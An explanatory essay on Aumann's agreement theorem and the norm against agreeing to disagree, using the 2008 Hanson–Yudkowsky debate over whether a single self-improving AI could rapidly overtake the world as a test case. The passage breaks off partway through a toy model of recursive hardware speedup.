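# The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on intelligence explosion as a test of the norm against agreeing to disagree

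## What do agreement theorems say, and what advice do people draw from them?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was a long exchange of blog posts, most of them from late 2008, about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who then worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit. They shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about errors in reasoning and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson doubted it. Months of argument moved neither man much. Their continued disagreement is notable because both held that two rational people should not knowingly go on disagreeing about a matter of fact. That view rests on a small body of mathematics that began in 1976, and whether the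 debate counts against it depends largely on what the mathematics assumes.

### Aumann's theorem

The founding result comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), who proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

The people in the theorem are Bayesians. Each assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and, on learning something, rules out the states inconsistent with it and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A *prior* is a person's probability for a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Two people have a *common prior* if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information, so any difference between their posteriors comes from a difference in information.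 A fact is *common knowledge* between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. For example, if they watch an event together and can see each other watching, the event becomes common knowledge.

The theorem doesn't require the two people to exchange reasons. They may have wholly different evidence and never mention it, as long as their two probabilities are common knowledge.

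The proof is short, and Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. The framework models each person's information as a partition of the possible states into cells. A person knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. We can find what is common knowledge by building a set of states, S. We begin with every state the first person cannot rule out when the true state holds. We then add every state the second person could not rule out if any of those states held, and keep alternating between the two people until S stops growing. The finished set consists of whole cells of the first person's partition and also of whole cells of the second person's.

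Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for an event E is q₁ and the second person's is q₂. Then the first person's posterior is q₁ in each of that person's cells Pⱼ inside S, so p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ · p(Pⱼ). Adding up over these cells gives p(E ∩ S) = q₁ · p(S), so the probability of E given S is q₁. The same sum over the second person's cells shows that this probability is also q₂. Since both sums use the same prior, q₁ = q₂.

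If the priors differ, the last step fails, because "the probability of E given S" then has two values. The need for common knowledge is less obvious, and Aumann gives an example to show that knowing each other's posteriors is not enough. There are four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first person can tell {*a*, *b*} from {*c*, *d*}, and the second can tell {*a*, *b*, *c*} from {*d*}. The event is {*a*, *d*} and the true state is *a*. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the second person cannot exclude *c*, and in *c* the first person would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore doesn't know whether the first knows the second's posterior, so the posteriors are not common knowledge and can differ.

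### One exchange in full

People usually reach common knowledge by talking, and the conversation can look odd, as a small example shows. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A learns only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. B learns only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each knows how the other's states are grouped but isn't told which group the other has learned. They want the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so the event is false. They take turns announcing their current probability and nothing else.

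| Step | Speaker | Announcement | States the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

A knows the state is 1, 2 or 3. Only one of these belongs to the event, so A says 1/3. A would also have said 1/3 from {4, 5, 6}, but would have said 0 from {7, 8, 9}, so the announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9. B learns nothing new from this, because B already knows the state is one of 1 to 4. Two of those four states belong to the event, so B says 1/2. B would have said 0 from {5, 6, 7, 8}, so B's announcement rules out 5 and 6 as well.

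Then A says 1/3 again, which gives B new information. In state 4, A would have started with {4, 5, 6}, B's answer would have ruled out 5 and 6, and A would have become certain. Since A did not, B rules out state 4, one of the two states on which B's 1/2 depended. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, so B moves to 1/3. To a bystander, A would look obstinate for repeating 1/3 after hearing a higher number from an equally rational person, but B changes its answer because A repeated it.

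The size of B's shift follows from a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the event is true, then as far as B can tell the state is 3 or 4. A repeats 1/3 only in state 3, so the probability of that evidence is 1/2. If the event is false, the state is 1 or 2, and A is certain to repeat 1/3. The ratio is therefore 1/2, which changes B's odds on the event from 1 to 1 into 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.

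### How the conversation must go

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this kind of conversation always ends in agreement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) restates the result for two Bayesians who have a common prior over finitely many states and take turns announcing their posteriors. They must eventually stop changing their minds, and when they stop they agree. Any announcement that gives the listener new information splits one of the listener's cells, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. Once announcements cause no more splits, the current posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

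Aumann's own paper has an example that comes closer to two experts arguing. Two people privately toss the same coin, and neither knows its bias or how many tosses the other had. One gets three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. They would have reached the same probabilities if one had tossed a single head and the other a single tail. Each might therefore suspect that the other's probability rests on fewer tosses and give more weight to their own. Aumann grants that they should revise their probabilities somewhat after the first exchange, but not obviously until they are equal. Reaching equality takes further rounds, in which each person's willingness to revise reveals how much evidence that person has.

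People who reach agreement this way may not arrive at the answer they would have reached by sharing all their information. The LessWrong review *We Can't Disagree Forever*, which takes its title from the 1982 paper, gives an example. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so repeating their estimates reveals nothing. Their agreement is common knowledge, but they would have known whether the dice matched if they had told each other their rolls.

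Rational people can look unreasonable on the way to agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a conversation in which two Bayesians keep repeating their different opinions for that many rounds and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper shows that any finite transcript of opinions could be the opening of a rational dialogue, provided that whenever one person claims complete certainty, the other agrees at once. This seems to be a problem for anyone who hopes to show from a transcript that two debaters were irrational.

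One of Hanson's own theorems makes it somewhat easier to show that a disagreement is irrational. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that, given common priors, no agent can tell another the direction in which the other's future estimate will differ from the agent's present one. In the nine-state exchange, for example, when B says 1/2, B thinks there is a 3/4 chance that A will answer 1/3 and a 1/4 chance that A will answer 1. The average of those answers, weighted by their chances, is 1/2, the same as B's own estimate. The result holds at any point in a conversation, even if new private information arrives along the way, which can prevent the 1982 process from ever converging. It therefore applies better than the older theorems to real arguments, which rarely reach a tidy end.

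It is easy to overlook that the result applies only to what one agent can *tell* the other. After the first announcement in the example, A knows privately that B will say 1/2, which is higher than A's 1/3. If A said so aloud, B would learn that A was in {1, 2, 3}, because from {4, 5, 6} A would have expected a lower reply on average. B would then answer 1/3, and the forecast would be wrong. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2004), gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, Alice replies with 90%, and Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. That is right if the average is taken over everything the conversation has left open, but it can be wrong if Alice privately knows more than her number has revealed.

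Even so, ordinary disagreement does not look like this. Rational opinions should move without a predictable drift and frequently leapfrog one another, but when one person says 5% and another says 90%, everybody present can predict that the first person's next figure will be well below 90%. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, reports seeing something like the rational pattern among mathematicians, who argue furiously at a blackboard and five minutes later are arguing just as furiously with their positions swapped. The slow trading of concessions that people regard as good political discussion is closer to haggling.

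Unpredictability also limits how probable the stubborn dialogues that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis allow can be. Suppose one person keeps saying 3/4 and the other keeps saying 1/4. After the first says 3/4, the reply must average 3/4 across the possibilities the public record leaves open. No reply can exceed 1, so the chance of one as low as 1/4 is at most one in three. The same limit applies when the first person answers 1/4 by repeating 3/4. Each further stubborn reply lowers the maximum chance by another factor of three, so ten in a row have a chance of less than 1 in 59,000 under the prior the two people share. The limit is weaker when the gap is narrower. In a five-announcement example that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct, the weights they assign give the stubborn sequence a chance of about 1 in 91. A long transcript of two people repeating widely separated estimates is therefore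 strong evidence, though not proof, that the model doesn't fit them.

### Doubt and limited time

Common knowledge is a very demanding condition, since people mishear and may suspect each other of posturing. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the theorem still holds approximately when people have confident belief instead of knowledge. In the terminology of Morris (1999), *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, a person *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least p. *Common p-belief* is defined like common knowledge, with p-belief replacing knowledge at every level. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's posteriors are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it.

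If p is 0.95, then, two people can differ by at most five percentage points, and they can differ by sixty points only if p is 0.4 or less. A little doubt about what the other person thinks therefore cannot account for a large disagreement. Morris showed that the looser 2(1 − p) bound holds even if the common p-belief appears only when each person ignores some of what they know, so the bound applies in more cases. However, all of these results assume a common prior, so they allow for doubt about the other person's opinion but not for different starting points.

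Another natural excuse for disagreeing is that agreement would take too long. Aaronson first conjectured this, then proved more or less the opposite. If two Bayesians with a common prior tell each other their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ by that prior, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²). To come within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, they need on the order of a thousand messages. That is a lot, but the number does not depend on how much the two people know. Each message can also be just a couple of bits instead of an exact estimate.

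The proof relies on the same absence of drift that Hanson identified. While the two estimates are likely to be at least ε apart, each message must, on average, change the listener's estimate noticeably, raising its variance under the shared prior by at least δε². An estimate that stays between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation so well that no observer could tell them from perfect Bayesians. The computing time this takes does not grow with the amount they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the modest target of agreeing within ten percentage points with 90% probability, the time is exponential in a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. The bound on messages is therefore a good reply to someone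 who claims to lack time to talk, but a much weaker one to someone who claims to lack time to think.

### From theorem to norm

The *agreement norm* is the advice that honest truth-seekers should not knowingly persist in a factual disagreement. Deriving it from Aumann's theorem takes a good deal of further argument, because the theorem describes two idealised agents who meet certain conditions, while the norm is meant for human beings, who may meet none of them. People often treat the norm as a plainer statement of the theorem. A commenter on the LessWrong wiki's entry for *Aumann's agreement theorem* complains about this habit of taking a disagreement alone as proof that somebody is being irrational.

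The theorem assumes that people have common priors. The norm's largest addition is the claim that they *ought* to, or at least that a difference in priors is no excuse for standing firm. Aumann took the assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Many Bayesians instead think that a person may start from any coherent prior and that rationality governs only the updating. Aumann allowed that the theorem might even count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, sidestep the question of which priors are rational and argue that people who disagree typically break standards they apply to everyone else.

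Sharing a prior is still not enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2014) identified four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem omits. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by conditioning, that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman then built cases in which two people share a prior, update it by conditioning, learn only truths and have common knowledge of their posteriors, yet disagree because one of those facts about them is not itself common knowledge. These cases prove that such disagreement is possible, but not that it is frequent or large. The missing common knowledge is a real problem for human debaters, who cannot inspect each other's priors and mostly cannot state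 their own.

The norm also needs some account of why people who cannot do the calculation should aim at its result, since imitating the result may otherwise do no good. Hanson offered one in a theorem about "Bayesian wannabes", agents who try to reason as Bayesians but make errors of computation. The obvious way to imitate the result is to split the difference, but agreement theorems don't support that. Bayesians agree because each works out what the other must have seen, and someone who moves halfway out of politeness skips that step. In the nine-state exchange, the midpoint of the two opening figures was 5/12, while the right answer was 1/3, A's figure from the start. The agreed figure can even lie outside the range of the opening ones. The LessWrong review describes two people who have each seen one flip of a biased coin, possibly the same flip, and who each put the chance that it favours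 heads at 90%. On hearing each other's estimates, both should move to about 94%.

Aaronson, who thinks the theorem has some force as advice, puts it more mildly. He says people should take disagreement from someone they respect as honest and rational as seriously as a conflict between two parts of themselves. This advice depends largely on whether the respect is deserved, which the theorem cannot establish because it assumes that both parties are rational. Aumann noted in 1976 that two people can think highly of each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of errors in working out their probabilities, by which he meant systematic biases rather than slips of arithmetic. Someone who sincerely believes that the other party has made such an error can accept the whole proof and still not change their mind.

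## What had each man said about disagreement before the debate?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about disagreement for years before their long debate about AI, and each had published views that readers could later hold him to. Hanson published his mostly in academic papers and Yudkowsky in blog posts, some of them written in reply to Hanson. They knew each other's positions well, and Cowen and Hanson thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of their paper on honest disagreement.

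### Hanson's case against disagreeing

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement *honest* if the two people respect each other's relevant abilities and each believes that the other's stated opinion is that person's best estimate of the truth, given their information and effort. People often think their own disagreements are honest in this sense, but Cowen and Hanson claim that this is usually a mistake.

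The main example is a car speeding away from a noise. John, at one window, thinks it is an old tan Ford, and Mary, at another, thinks it is a newer brown Chevy. Either could be wrong, and if Mary only wants to know what the car was, she has no reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. She might have a reason if John is nearsighted and she isn't, but then John should also favour her impression. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, they should also pool what they know about that, such as who wears glasses. A claim to have better judgement is therefore another factual claim, and the other person's opinion of it is also evidence.

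Cowen and Hanson answer the obvious objection, that real people are not ideal reasoners, by comparing a person to a company. The company's staff are full of biases, but its chief executive wants the truth, treats their reports as raw data and corrects for their slant. Two such companies should not knowingly issue conflicting statements, however foolish their employees. If people have a "rational core" that can treat the rest of the mind in the same way, their other faults don't excuse disagreement.

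Even a rational core has limited computing power, and Hanson dealt with that in a 2003 paper, *For Savvy Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* *Bayesian wannabes* are prone to error, but they can imagine being Bayesians and want their estimates to be as close as possible to those they would give if they were. The paper's theorem concerns quantities that have the same value in every possible state of the world, such as the millionth digit of pi. Private information is no help in estimating these. As Cowen and Hanson summarise the result, if two wannabes do some easy calculations and would never knowingly disagree about a quantity of this kind, they cannot knowingly disagree about any other matter of fact either.

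So if two such people knowingly disagree about the car, they must also disagree about something on which their private information has no bearing. In Hanson's proof, this is average error, meaning how far a person's way of reasoning goes wrong when averaged over all possible states. Neither of them can then defend the disagreement by saying "I know something you don't", and the dispute about the car becomes a dispute about who reasons worse. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree, because two people can get a digit of pi wrong in different ways.

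### Where priors come from

None of this helps if the two people simply have different priors, as Cowen and Hanson admit, so they ask which priors could explain the disagreements we see. People can't be born with an opinion on every topic, since there are far more topics than bits in human DNA. But they could be born believing that they reason better than other people. Combined with the accidents of mood and framing that shape first impressions, that single belief can produce endless disagreements. Surveys suggest that the belief is common. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

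With a *self-favouring prior* of this kind, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, and also that if he had been Mary, Mary would have been the better reasoner. But who reasons better should depend on things like intelligence, experience and education, not on which of the two people "I" refers to. Hanson calls this requirement indexical independence.

In the paper, Cowen and Hanson base their case for calling typical disagreements dishonest on the observation that people object to self-favouring priors in others, so they don't need to prove that such priors are irrational. People complain about the school administrator who picks his own son for an award, or the manager who insists on giving the big sales presentation himself. Anyone who makes these complaints while trusting their own judgement in the same way is breaking a standard they apply to everyone else. Cowen and Hanson use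 "dishonest" in a special sense, because they think most people believe what they say and are deceiving themselves. They acknowledge that a reader can avoid their conclusion by accepting self-favouring priors as rational and no longer criticising other people for having them.

Hanson's own view of priors was stricter. A person's beliefs about how they came to have their prior, and how easily they might have been given someone else's, make up a *pre-prior*. Hanson argued that a rational person's prior should be what they get by updating their pre-prior on the fact that they received that prior. Suppose two sisters disagree about the age of the car because one inherited a more suspicious temperament. Which temperament each sister inherited had nothing to do with the car, so learning it gives neither sister any evidence about the car's age, and their priors on that question should be the same.

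In *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, Hanson (2006) concludes that people have no basis for thinking their own prior leads to more accurate beliefs unless they have some basis for thinking that the process that produced it was substantially better at tracking the truth. Someone who thinks any coherent prior is permissible can reject the demand for consistency with a pre-prior. Someone who accepts the demand can still disagree if they can point to a better origin for their own prior. A good scientific education might qualify if the other person's belief came from childhood indoctrination.

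### How few people could pass

Cowen and Hanson call a person *meta-rational* if they seek the truth honestly, form opinions as though they understood the theory of disagreement, and avoid self-favouring priors. Two meta-rational people who talked for long enough should recognise each other and stop having self-favouring disagreements. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational and each person has C long conversations, there should be about f²CN/2 pairs like this. Two million academics, with a thousand conversations each and one meta-rational person in ten thousand, should produce about ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships where the agreement has a more obvious explanation.

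They describe the calculation as crude, and it is, since ten pairs among two million academics would be easy to miss. They still conclude from it that nobody, themselves included, has much ground for confidence in their own meta-rationality.

Their practical advice is accordingly cautious. They recognize that nobody can agree with everyone, since other people disagree among themselves, and suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do. These signs include self-interest, emotional arousal and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. But they warn that a self-deceiver would pick whichever signs counted against the opponent.

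### Yudkowsky's objection to modesty

Yudkowsky accepted Aumann's theorem but not the advice he thought Hanson was drawing from it. In a December 2006 post on *Overcoming Bias*, he named that advice the *modesty argument*. According to this argument, two people who still disagree after discussing their reasons should each shift towards the other until they agree. He said he and Hanson had been arguing about it for a long time.

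Yudkowsky's main objection was that the advice reverses cause and effect. Bayesians agree as a result of trying to be accurate. Accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will maps that one person invents without looking at the city. In the comments, he doubted that people could repair their disagreements by copying Bayesians' agreement without the process that produces it.

Yudkowsky took seriously a mathematical argument for splitting the difference. Forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose one person gives a true claim 99% and another gives it 1%. Their scores are about −0.01 and −4.61, an average of −2.31. If both move to 50%, each scores −0.69. When people with different probabilities all move to the average, their average score always improves, because the logarithm curve bends downwards.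 But only the person who was wrong gains, while the other person's score gets worse.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a creationist who proposes that they both assign natural selection a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky might accept out of altruism, if he cared about the creationist's accuracy as much as his own, but he would not learn anything about natural selection by doing so.

A defender of modesty can answer that neither party knows which of them is wrong, so both should take the bargain. Yudkowsky replied that two people's positions are not symmetrical just because both can say the same words. A dreamer may be convinced that he is awake, but that gives a person who is awake no reason to doubt that he is. Yudkowsky first turned against modesty when he imagined the day the first superintelligent machine comes into being. Nearly everyone who had ever believed themselves superintelligent would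 have been deluded, but it would be absurd for the machine to conclude that it was probably deluded too.

Yudkowsky also gave a real example, a recorded call between a customer of the phone company Verizon and five levels of customer support. The customer could not get any of them to see the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents per kilobyte. Yudkowsky found the idea that the customer should have moved towards their arithmetic incredible.

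These examples make it hard to defend modesty as a rule without exceptions. They are a much weaker guide to ordinary disputes, because Yudkowsky picked cases in which the reader already knows who is right. He admitted that he could not fully explain when modesty applies. He wrote that he used his own discretion, knowing that this might be biased in his favour, because being modest every time seemed much worse.

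Hanson addressed this weakness in the comments. He granted that such cases might exist but asked how someone could tell they were in one, since merely feeling that you are is very unreliable evidence. He argued that people are far too quick to think the other side is obviously wrong, so we should use this explanation less often than we feel inclined to until we have reason to believe we are less prone to this error than others. He suspected a selection effect in the Verizon example: the recording became famous because the customer was right, but the company is probably right in most such calls.

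Hanson also denied that he needed an exact procedure for resolving disagreements. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.9, we can tell them that the two must add up to one without knowing the right numbers. We might suggest scaling them down to 0.25 and 0.75 to show that a reasonable option is available. He meant his suggestion of moving to a middle position as the same kind of example. Hanson's view was therefore looser than the modesty argument as Yudkowsky stated it, and Yudkowsky conceded that he might have attacked a straw man.

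In a comment in that thread, Yudkowsky said he would follow the modest procedure with someone he regarded as an equal. He balked at it only when the dispute was about rationality itself, or when he doubted that the other person was his equal.

### Finney's two complications

The cryptographer Hal Finney, who also wrote for the blog, was more sympathetic to agreement than Yudkowsky was, but he quickly found a fault in Yudkowsky's wording of the modesty argument. He pointed out that Bayesians don't always move towards each other. In his example, two coins are tossed, one fair and one biased. Two people each see a different coin and estimate the probability that both are heads. One says 50% and the other says 60%. Either would have said zero after seeing tails, so each can tell that the other saw heads, and both go to 100%. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the advice for human beings who already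 have common knowledge that they disagree, and these two never do.

In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, Finney argues that a third party who always defers to a committed partisan will end up persuaded by whichever side spoke last. He illustrates this with a joke about a village rabbi who hears two neighbours quarrel over a pear tree and tells each of them that he is right. When the rabbi's wife objects that they can't both be right, he tells her that she is right too. A rational person cannot be in that position, because anyone who can predict how a conversation will change their opinion should have changed it already.

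Finney concluded that a partisan who is very unlikely to change their mind probably doesn't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem, and that in a world full of such people the theorem offers little guidance on what to believe. He also described a case in which disagreement is stable and reasonable because two people are both rational and honest but each doubts that the other is. Such a disagreement lacks the mutual respect that the phrase "agree to disagree" usually implies. A third person whom they both trusted could bring them together by reaching agreement with each in turn.

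### The rhythm of disagreement

Eighteen months after the post on modesty, Yudkowsky's *The Rhythm of Disagreement* (2008) went through cases to try to show how he used his discretion. In one, he found an error in a book on causality by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and sent Pearl a correction. Pearl confirmed the error but said that the correction was wrong too. Yudkowsky didn't follow the explanation but accepted it anyway, because he thought Pearl was unlikely to get the same problem wrong again after a warning.

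Yudkowsky was slower to give way to the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who set him a puzzle. Two envelopes hold different sums of money. You open one and may then switch to the other. Thrun asked whether any method gives you a better than even chance of ending up with the larger sum, however the sums were chosen. Yudkowsky said no. Thrun's answer was to switch at random, with a probability that falls steadily as the sum you see rises. The probability of switching is then higher if you see the smaller sum (s) than if you see the larger (t), so your chance of ending up with the larger sum is 1/2 + (s − t)/2, which is always above one half. Yudkowsky insisted that this couldn't work, but he was wrong. He decided that next time he would put a lower probability on someone like Thrun having made a mathematical mistake.

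On other subjects Yudkowsky did not give way at all. Aumann is an Orthodox Jew, and Yudkowsky wrote that when he learned this, he did not consider for a fraction of a second that Aumann might be right about religion. He added that any view of disagreement under which he should not disagree with Aumann must be wrong. He was curious about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reasons when he read that Dennett thought a technological singularity vanishingly unlikely. He lost some respect for the psychologist Steven Pinker after reading Pinker's view that we would never know whether a machine was conscious.

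Yudkowsky closed *The Rhythm of Disagreement* by advising readers to be less ready to disagree with a large majority than a small one, and less ready outside their expertise than within it. He also told them to attend to the arguments themselves and never to let a debate become about tribal status.

Hanson commented that the pattern looked tribal to him. In his reading, Yudkowsky thought less of people who disagreed with him on questions where he had strong commitments, but was readier to change his mind about a question if the other person had agreed with him on key topics and impressed him with their technical ability. A commenter called Unknown went through the cases and concluded that Yudkowsky changed his mind only on questions he had not already considered. The partial exception involved the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested building an AI that only answers questions and whose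 continued support for the idea had led Yudkowsky to keep reconsidering it. Unknown argued that a surprising disagreement should make you think it more likely both that the other person is unreasonable and that you are wrong.

Yudkowsky asked how he was supposed to decide whom to trust, if not by how well people had handled other questions. The question was fair, and Hanson had no simple answer. Judging people this way becomes circular only when the evidence that someone reasons badly is their position on the question in dispute, because then no disagreement could count against one's own view. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's practice looked much like his own. Hanson had disagreed with the health economist David Cutler about medicine and attributed Cutler's view to wishful thinking, while accepting that Cutler was clearly the greater expert. Hanson replied that he did not offer his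 disagreements as a model of rationality. Both men's disagreements could be read as reason or as tribalism, and telling which would take closer study.

### What they shared

In the Sequences, his long series of blog essays, Yudkowsky wrote that, whatever their other disputes, he and Hanson both thought it followed from Aumann's theorem that "common knowledge of a factual disagreement shows someone must be irrational". People sometimes cite this sentence for both men's views, but it is Yudkowsky's account of what they agreed on. It also goes further than Hanson's paper with Cowen, which argued about honesty and left the question of rationality open. Hanson later used very similar words himself. In his post *On Disagreement, Again*, he wrote that if two people can foresee that they will differ, at least one is not listening enough and "someone is being stubbornly irrational".

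The sentence leaves open which person is irrational, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to decide. Hanson thought that both people should start by assuming they were equally likely to be at fault, and that anyone who claimed an exception needed evidence other than a feeling of being right. Yudkowsky thought that a person could sometimes simply see who was at fault, and that pretending otherwise would make them less accurate. He still held this view in 2017, when he attacked what he called modest epistemology at much greater length.

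In a dispute between the two of them, though, the norms should have had similar implications. Under Hanson's, he had to shift toward Yudkowsky's view unless he had independent grounds for thinking that he reasoned better than Yudkowsky, and under Yudkowsky's, he had to shift toward Hanson's view if he regarded Hanson as an equal. Either man could keep his view without breaking his own rule only if he judged himself the better reasoner on the question.

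Bostrom thought Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the singularity would be a good test of the norm against agreeing to disagree. In the comments on *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, he noted that they had discussed the subject many times but had always seemed to stop too early. They knew the theory of disagreement, respected each other and had some expertise in the subject. He wanted them to continue until they either agreed or could at least say exactly what they disagreed about and how each justified persisting. Yudkowsky replied that this was the general idea, but that he wanted to write more of the groundwork first.

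## What did they disagree about in 2008?

Bostrom soon got the longer discussion he had asked for. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) dates the debate on *Overcoming Bias* from June to December 2008, and the two men wrote most of it in the four weeks after 12 November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints fifty-five of the posts, all but three written by Hanson or Yudkowsky, with many of the comments they left for each other.

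Hanson listed a good deal of common ground in *Setting the Stage*. He and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly about how it would arrive. Hanson thought that *emulations*, computer copies of particular human brains, would probably come first, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly.

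Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and judged that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Those are odds of less than 1 to 99 and more than 1 to 9, so Hanson would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 11 to move from his own estimate to the one he attributed to Yudkowsky.

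### Yudkowsky's claim

The event in dispute, soon nicknamed *foom*, is a fast, local jump in one AI system's capability, driven largely by self-improvement, that leaves it far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes Good's argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

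Yudkowsky stated his position most plainly near the end of the debate, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his views without arguing for them. He held that a well-designed mind could do more than a human while using less data and computation. It could therefore learn all it needed from a small group of programmers and, later, from text available online. At some stage in its development, it would become able to make large, repeated improvements to itself, and its capability would then rise sharply until it neared the limits of its hardware. He thought the AI would reach this stage by the time it could write its own textbook on AI theory, and probably well before.

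Yudkowsky based several of his arguments on the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lineages split only a few million years ago. The human brain is roughly four times as large by volume, yet humans build technological civilisations and chimpanzees don't, however many of them there are. If each increase in intelligence were much harder than the last, natural selection, which cannot plan and applied roughly constant pressure, should have slowed drastically on the way to human beings. It did not, so he inferred that the returns on improving a mind don't fall off sharply anywhere below the human level.

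That leaves open what happens above the human level. Yudkowsky argued that the human level was nothing special. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a civilisation, less intelligent creatures would have been having the debate instead, so humans should be close to the least intelligent beings that could have it. He also thought human minds had obvious flaws that a designer could correct. He said scientists spend most of their time following false leads, clinging to silly ideas or going to the bathroom, and guessed that cutting out this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold.

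Hanson didn't see how this followed. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. A list of flaws shows that a better mind is possible, but not how quickly anyone, including an AI, could find the corrections.

The chimpanzee comparison is stronger, since it concerns improvements that actually happened, but it is a single case, as Yudkowsky concedes in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). He adds that evolution works very differently from human thought. He guesses that one improvement in our ancestors opened the way to the next. Modelling other people may have led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded wit. He writes that "we fell up the stairs". An AI's designers might or might not find a similar series of improvements.

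Yudkowsky had a simpler argument about hardware. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. A program that could think as well as a person and take full advantage of that difference in speed would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. He also pointed out that our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

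### Recursion

Yudkowsky considered recursion the most important part of the case. He distinguished between what does the improving and what is improved. Natural selection produces better animals, but those animals hardly ever change how natural selection works. Scientists produce better technology, but they do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. There have been a few exceptions. Sex changed how evolution searches for new designs, and writing and science changed how people think. An AI able to redesign itself would be different because every improvement could make it better at finding the next one.

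Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses a story about a friend's finances to explain why feedback has to be repeatable and strong enough to matter. The friend earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He then buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and believes he has discovered compound interest. His total earnings still rise in a straight line, only slightly more steeply. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow exponentially, at 4% a year.

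Yudkowsky then built a toy model from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. With suitable units, the speed of computers at time t is

s = eᵗ.

Now suppose that the chip engineers, and the whole economy around them, are themselves software running on the chips they make. Their progress no longer depends on the calendar but on how much time they have experienced, y. The speed of computers is then eʸ. Since the engineers experience time at the speed of their computers,

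dy/dt = eʸ.

To solve this, multiply both sides by e⁻ʸ, which gives e⁻ʸ dy/dt = 1. The left side is the rate of change of −e⁻ʸ, so −e⁻ʸ = t − C for some constant C, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

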